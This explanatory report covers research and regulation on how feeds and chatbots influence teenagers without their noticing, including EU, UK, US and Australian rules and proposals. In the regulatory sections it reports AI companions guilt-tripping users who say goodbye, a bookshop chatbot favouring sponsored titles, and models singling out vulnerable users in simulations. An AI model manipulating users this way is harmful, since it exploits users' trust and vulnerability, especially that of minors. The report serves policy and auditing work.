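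For *Teens, Tech, and Talk* (2025), Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs surveyed pupils at five secondary schools in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, in August and September 2023. They asked about My AI, a chatbot built into the messaging app Snapchat. Of the 303 pupils in the analysis, who were 16 on average, 69.8% had sent it at least one message. The odds of never having used it were 39% higher with each extra year of age.

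Younger users also reported more positive feelings after chatting, though average scores were low overall. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), pupils averaged 2.0 for positive feelings such as enthusiasm and 1.6 for negative ones such as distress.

This survey counts pupils as users even if they only sent My AI a single joke, so the 69.8% figure is weak evidence of attachment. Most of the pupils came from well-off families, and they answered only a few months after the chatbot became free to all users, when many may have tried it out of curiosity. Vanhoffelen and colleagues asked about feelings rather than beliefs, and they surveyed the pupils only once, so they can't show whether anything changed with longer use.

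Where researchers have looked at the order, mental health problems seem to come before dependence on AI. Huang and colleagues (2024), cited by Vanhoffelen and colleagues, surveyed several thousand adolescents twice. Those with more mental health problems in the first survey were more dependent on AI by the second, partly because they used it for company or escape. Dependence in the first survey didn't predict later mental health problems. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* also links emotional dependence on AI with anxiety and emotional abuse, but it surveyed people only once, so it can't show which came first.

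Dependence may still do harm. Two surveys can miss effects that come and go between them, and a teenager who turns to a chatbot because they feel low may still stop seeing friends. But comparing heavy users with light users will exaggerate the damage, because some heavy users already felt low. The month-long trials that randomly assigned chatbots to adults avoid this problem, and they found almost no average effect on wellbeing.

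### Short videos and attention

A feed or chatbot might also change how well teenagers concentrate and reason, which could affect how they respond to persuasion. *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen et al., 2025) pooled 71 studies of short-video use with 98,299 participants. Heavier users tended to have weaker attention (r = −0.38) and weaker self-control on tasks that require holding back a response (r = −0.41). The results were similar for young people and adults.

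A correlation of −0.38 is fairly large for this field. If both measures follow bell curves, then in a random pair of people, the one who watched more short videos would have the weaker attention about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link. But people who find it hard to concentrate may prefer short videos. Nagata and colleagues' review describes evidence of this in boys, whose hyperactivity and inattention came before problematic social media use.

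*Social Media Use Trajectories and Cognitive Performance in Adolescents* (Nagata et al., 2025) followed 6,554 American children from about age 9 to 13. Those whose social media use increased, even to only about an hour a day, later did slightly worse on reading and vocabulary tests than those who used almost none. Test scores are more reliable than children's opinions of their own attention. But parents decide when a child gets a phone, and families who wait may also read more at home, which could explain some of the difference.

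Studies of this kind usually ask people how much they use their phones, and people are poor judges of that. A 2021 review by Parry and colleagues found that self-reported use had a correlation of only 0.38 with use that devices had recorded. If people's errors are random, they hide part of any real link. A true correlation of 0.20 between use and some outcome would shrink to

0.20 × 0.38 ≈ 0.08

The errors may not be random, though. A teenager who feels guilty about their phone might overestimate how much they use it and also give gloomier answers about everything else, which would create an apparent link where none exists. With better measurement, the association could therefore turn out to be larger or smaller.

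The same small average can also come from very different patterns of change. An average change of 0.05 SD in a survey could mean that every teenager changed by 0.05 SD, which hardly matters to any of them, or that one in twenty changed by a full SD and the rest not at all. Regehr's school leaders described something like the second pattern, with a very small number of boys "absolutely fixed on their views". Researchers need a large sample to learn much about one pupil in twenty.

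### Practising with a chatbot

The evidence that a chatbot can interfere with learning is stronger, because it comes from a randomised experiment. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports the experiment, which involved nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they took a test without any help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others could use either a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT or a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers.

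| How pupils practised | Practice score, compared with books only | Test score without help, compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% higher | about the same |

Many pupils had used the ordinary chatbot to get answers, so they got less practice at working them out. When the researchers asked, these pupils didn't realise they had learned less than the others. This is one of the few experiments on teenagers in which a chatbot affected its users without their noticing, though it affected their skills rather than their opinions.

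Pupils took the test straight after practising in each session, so the result shows that they learned less of that day's maths, not that using a chatbot for months weakens reasoning in general. The tutoring version shows that the harm depended on how the chatbot helped, but it didn't improve test scores, even though pupils did far better during practice.

### Does weaker attention make people easier to persuade?

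Nguyen's team pooled results from tests of cognition and mental health, and Bastani's pupils took maths tests. None of this research measured persuasion, and no participants went on to read a slanted article or talk to a chatbot with a hidden aim.

Older experiments suggest that weaker attention would make teenagers easier or harder to persuade depending on the message. In 1976, Petty, Wells and Brock had university students listen to an argument while keeping track of marks that flashed on a screen. Distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less persuasive, because the students had less attention to spare for noticing flaws or taking in good points. The distraction lasted only a few minutes, and a teenager whose attention has weakened over several years might respond differently.

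In the British political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the chatbots that made the most factual claims were the most persuasive. A teenager who has had little practice checking arguments might accept more of those claims, including the false ones, though one with a short attention span might stop reading early and see fewer of them.

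## Which rules and design changes address influence that users do not notice?

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions, whether or not those people notice. The original proposal covered only "subliminal techniques". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

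The Act leaves its main terms undefined, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on how to interpret them. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

### What the ban covers

A company breaks the ban only if four conditions hold. It must sell, provide or use an AI system, and the system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour, and the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Most commercial feeds and chatbots meet the first condition, so disputes will be about the other three.

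The European Commission counts flashed images and inaudible sounds as subliminal. It also includes techniques that leave people unaware of the influence, how it works or what it does to their decisions, which would cover influence that people do not notice even when they can see or hear the content. One of its examples is misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people overlook the rest. The bookshop chatbot that praised sponsored titles and said little about the others did something similar.

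Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine free choice, typically by exploiting biases or weaknesses. Manipulative tactics that a chatbot learned from its training data or from people's ratings can qualify, even if no human intended the manipulation. Techniques can also qualify when people are aware of the pressure but can't control or resist it. The Commission's reading is therefore closer to Klenk's account of manipulation, which includes open pressure, than to Susser and colleagues' account, which requires concealment. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. A chatbot's ordinary factual mistakes usually don't count as deceptive if the company has warned users and taken precautions.

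A technique materially distorts behaviour only if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. A "minor influence" isn't enough. Authorities normally consider the average person in the affected group, but they can consider particular individuals when a system tailors its approach to each user.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should consider how severe it is, how long it lasts and how vulnerable the affected people are. The ban would almost certainly not cover the bookshop chatbot, because choosing the wrong novel does little harm. The chatbot would be more likely to break EU consumer law, which does not require significant harm and under which even accurate information can count as misleading if its presentation distorts a purchase.

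### A feed that shifts tastes slowly

A feed could show someone slightly angrier political clips each week and, after a year, leave them more hostile to the other party without their noticing the change.

The Commission's broad reading of "subliminal" might cover a feed's influence, because the user sees every clip but not its effect. However, the guidelines also give personalised recommendations as an example of lawful persuasion, provided they rest on transparent algorithms and on users' preferences and controls. A company that lets users set their preferences would surely cite that example, but its feed may have helped to form those preferences.

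Distortion is harder to establish. Each clip has only a minor influence, and the guidelines don't make clear whether authorities may add up hundreds of minor influences to reach a material one. They mention cumulative effects, but as a factor in judging how severe a harm is. The Act also refers to a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken, but someone whose tastes drift for a year may never make an identifiable decision because of that drift.

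Even a large total shift across many people might not count as significant harm. The Commission accepts that the number of people affected matters, but says the effect on individuals must always be significant too. A feed that moved ten million voters by 0.1 standard deviations each could change a close election without significantly harming any one of them. This is probably the largest gap in the ban's coverage of influence that builds up unnoticed.

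Proving that a feed harmed a user is also hard. Authorities need to show only a plausible causal link, but evidence that a user grew angrier over a year of watching angry clips doesn't establish one, because the anger may have come first. Usually only the company can compare the user with similar people who had a different feed. The case would be easier if a feed kept showing dieting videos to a teenager with an eating disorder, because the harm is obvious and the company could have foreseen it.

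### A companion that pleads

When an AI companion answers every goodbye by pleading that it needs the user, the technique is easier to classify because it relies on guilt and probably makes a false claim about the software's needs. The pleading is not exempt from the ban just because the user can see it.

The other conditions are harder to meet. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, pleading kept people about 26 seconds longer than a neutral farewell did. If that happened once a day, it would cost the user

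26 seconds × 365 ≈ 9,500 seconds, or about 2.6 hours a year

Most people lose more time than that looking for their keys. On its own, the pleading would be too weak to break the ban.

An emotional cue that causes no serious harm by itself could still be part of a pattern that does. The Commission's examples of psychological harm include a companion whose emotional cues make users dependent and encourage addiction-like behaviour, with suicide as a possible result. Its examples of lawful systems include a companion that engages people more by seeming human but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The two might look the same for the first month. The Commission recognises that psychological harm can build up before anyone sees it, but a company or regulator still has to predict which kind of companion it is dealing with.

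Children have somewhat more protection. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Authorities don't have to show that the system impaired the child's ability to make an informed decision, but they still have to show material distortion of behaviour and likely significant harm. The Commission recommends a precautionary approach for children. Loneliness doesn't qualify an adult for this protection, because the Commission doesn't regard it as a specific social or economic situation.

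### Rules on feeds and companions for minors

Other EU rules apply even without significant harm. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires companies to explain how their recommenders work and to protect minors. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their designs create, and offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Since August 2026, companies have also had to make clear that a chatbot is an AI, as McNeil (2026) reports in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. That prevents one kind of deception, but people who fall in love with a companion generally know it is an AI, and warnings about bias have often failed to reduce a chatbot's influence.

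The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, is one of two newer proposals that go further. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that AI companions accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The rule would also apply to general chatbots, so a company couldn't escape it by calling its product an assistant. If a companion pleaded with users to stay when they said goodbye, that would be much easier to challenge under this wording than under the AI Act.

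Roeingh asks how a company could test for a harm that may only appear over time. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues is one model, but it involved adults, and a small company could hardly afford a 2,000-person trial for every update.

The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty obligations (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It would ban "dark patterns", design tricks that push people into decisions, and let users turn off addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Fines could reach 6% of global turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*, 2026). The Act and one other proposal are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and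 Palumbo, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, 2026). Neither is law yet.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that it still leaves too much to users. That criticism is especially strong for influence people don't notice, because someone who thinks their feed merely reflects their interests has no reason to look for an off switch.

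In the United States, the most specific rules come from the states. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell people that a companion is an AI if they might otherwise be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the companion must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that it isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue, so they needn't wait for a regulator to act (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). But a teenager who talks to a companion for half an hour every night would never see the three-hour reminder, and the law doesn't restrict what a companion may say when a user says goodbye.

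Another California law, SB 976, bars platforms from giving minors personalised "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. In September 2025, a federal appeals court allowed most of it to stand while a legal challenge continued. That ruling was about free speech, and the court didn't decide whether such feeds change what teenagers believe.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test companion chatbots for effects on children. The orders gather information and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

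### Lawsuits and a bankruptcy

Several families have sued Character.AI, saying that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss one such case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and let the family try to prove that the app is a product with a defective design.

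Mills reports that five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms were settled. No court decided what caused the deaths, so the settlements don't establish whether the chatbots were responsible, but they give companies a financial reason to change their designs. Mills also reports that Italy fined Replika €5 million under privacy law, partly over its age checks.

Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in late 2025. On 12 October 2026, it filed for bankruptcy to sell itself under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blames "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and says it will wind the platform down if nobody makes a suitable bid. Besides facing lawsuits, the company was using up a lot of cash, according to Koebler's (2026) reading of the court documents in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents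 Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

Closing a companion app ends its influence, but it also takes the companion away, which could hurt the most attached users.

### Keeping under-16s off social media

Since December 2025, Australia has required the main platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Britain is following Australia's example, as Dent (2026) reported in *UK will ban social media for children under 16*.

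The British rules would apply from 26 May 2027. The government put them before Parliament on 8 December 2026, and Smalley (2026), in *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media*, expects Parliament to approve them. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026), the rules cover platforms that show people other users' content and either have an infinite feed or combine persuasive features, such as likes or a recommender, with prominent ways to interact with other users. The government expects the rules to cover TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat, but not messaging apps. By May, it also plans to propose rules that switch autoplay off by default for 16- and 17-year-olds.

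Self (2026) reports in *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027* that companies that fail to enforce the age limit could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A platform that drops the features covered by the rules would be exempt. Critics see this exemption as a loophole, but it also rewards companies for changing their designs. The wording may still miss some influence that users do not notice. For example, a site could offer children ten videos at a time, with no way to interact with anyone, and still choose every video by predicted watch time.

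The big advantage of an age limit over labels and off switches is that it doesn't depend on children noticing anything. It can also help families with a problem they can't solve alone. A 13-year-old who quits Instagram misses what her friends do there, but she misses much less if they have to leave too. The audits of TikTok and YouTube also showed that platforms haven't reliably protected younger users on their own.

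The evidence for choosing 16 in particular is weak. The two Science Museum studies had conflicting results on whether older teenagers are easier to influence than young adults, and both were about judging risks rather than using social media.

The main weakness in the case for a ban is that no randomised experiment has shown that ordinary feeds change adolescents' beliefs or lasting preferences. Some supporters worry more about contact with strangers, lost sleep or bullying, and the evidence on those has to be judged separately. A ban also removes benefits as well as harms. Constantin (2026) reports in *UK under-16 social media ban* that child-safety charities that had campaigned for online protection feared a blanket ban could backfire.

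Children could also scroll without an account or move to smaller and possibly more harmful platforms, the Liberal Democrat politician Anna Sabine told Self. The government plans further rules on features available without an account. A companion chatbot that shows no content from other users appears to fall outside the ban, so some children might replace a feed with a companion, which may not be better for them.

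The ban could at least produce better evidence. Researchers could compare teenagers a few months over 16 with teenagers a few months under, who should be alike in most other ways. Suppose that 70% of the older group and 30% of the younger one used the restricted platforms, and their attitudes differed by 0.02 SD. The estimated effect of using the platforms would be

0.02 ÷ (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.05 SD

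This would measure only the effect of the first few months of access, and it would miss any change that spread through friends. But it would come closer to a fair comparison than any long-term study of teenagers so far.

### Changing the design instead

A ban for under-16s does not protect adults, who took part in nearly all the experiments on undetected influence. Changes to the products could protect both groups. The table lists four that researchers have tested.

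| Design change | Result | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off X's algorithm | No significant change in opinions | American adults, seven weeks |
| Reranking posts on three platforms | Hostility between parties fell by 0.027 SD | American adults, several months |
| Making a chatbot colder | About as helpful and less engaging, with less sadness at losing it | British adults, four weeks |
| Answering goodbyes neutrally | People stayed 16 seconds instead of 42 to 98 | American adults, one session |

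The result from X weakens the case for laws that rely on an alternative feed or an off switch. A better switch might also list the accounts users followed because of a recommendation and let them unfollow those accounts, which otherwise stay in the feed. This would cost little to build, but nobody seems to have tested whether people would use it or whether their opinions would change.

Letting people describe the feed they want has a similar limit, because their requests may reflect tastes that the old feed encouraged. If a platform asked new users what they wanted and showed them their answers a year later, they could at least see how their wishes had changed.

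Reducing a chatbot's warmth looks more promising, since an assistant could apparently claim fewer feelings without becoming less useful. But people who want company use a chatbot for its warmth. Warmth also made almost no difference to wellbeing in the four-week trial, so a rule against it would have to be justified by concern about users' attachment to the chatbot.

Of the four measures, limiting pressure on users who say goodbye has the strongest case. The pressure has no obvious benefit for users, the neutral alternative works immediately, and companies can do without the pressure, as the wellbeing app Flourish does. Users would lose almost nothing from the change, though it would address only a small part of a companion's influence.

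Protections for minors also depend on knowing who is a minor. Britain's data protection regulator reviewed 14 providers of age checks and concluded that the checks can work without threatening people's privacy, Smalley reports. They can still misjudge age. In a hypothetical example, a service for people 16 and over uses software that estimates age from a face, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of two years. If the service admits everyone who looks at least 16, it lets in about 31% of people who have just turned 15. If it admits only those who look at least 18, that falls to about 7%, but it also turns away 84% of people who have just turned 16, who then have to prove their age some other way. Any imperfect check involves this trade-off between admitting people who are too young and turning away people who are old enough.

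### What outsiders would need to see

Some rules are easy for outsiders to check. An auditor can say goodbye to a companion 200 times and count the manipulative replies. If there are none, as with Flourish, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, because a companion with that rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.015)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Test accounts are much less useful if a system singles out vulnerable people, as models did in the simulations by Williams, Carroll and colleagues. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an auditor who invented 100 users at random would have a 13% chance of including no vulnerable ones (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Even if one or two were included, the average result would still look fine. Auditors should therefore deliberately create many vulnerable test users and report the results for those users separately.

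Auditors need the company's logs to study slow changes in real people. The logs should record what each person saw, what the system could have shown instead, and which version of the ranking algorithm was running. The version matters because a company may change its algorithm during a study, as Facebook did in 2020.

The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit and to give approved researchers access to data for studying certain risks. A companion app may not count as an online platform, in which case those duties don't apply. Its conversation logs would also be far more private than a list of videos. A company could run an agreed test on its own servers and release only the totals, such as how often the companion discouraged users from seeing friends. An auditor could check a sample of conversations from users who had consented.

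Logs record behaviour, so even complete ones can't show whether someone's beliefs have changed or whether they noticed. Platforms constantly run experiments that give random groups of users different versions of a product. Regulators could require a few of these experiments to include the same short survey before the change and several months after it, asking users what they believe and how much they think their views have changed. Including adolescents whose parents had agreed would also begin to provide the missing evidence on that age group.
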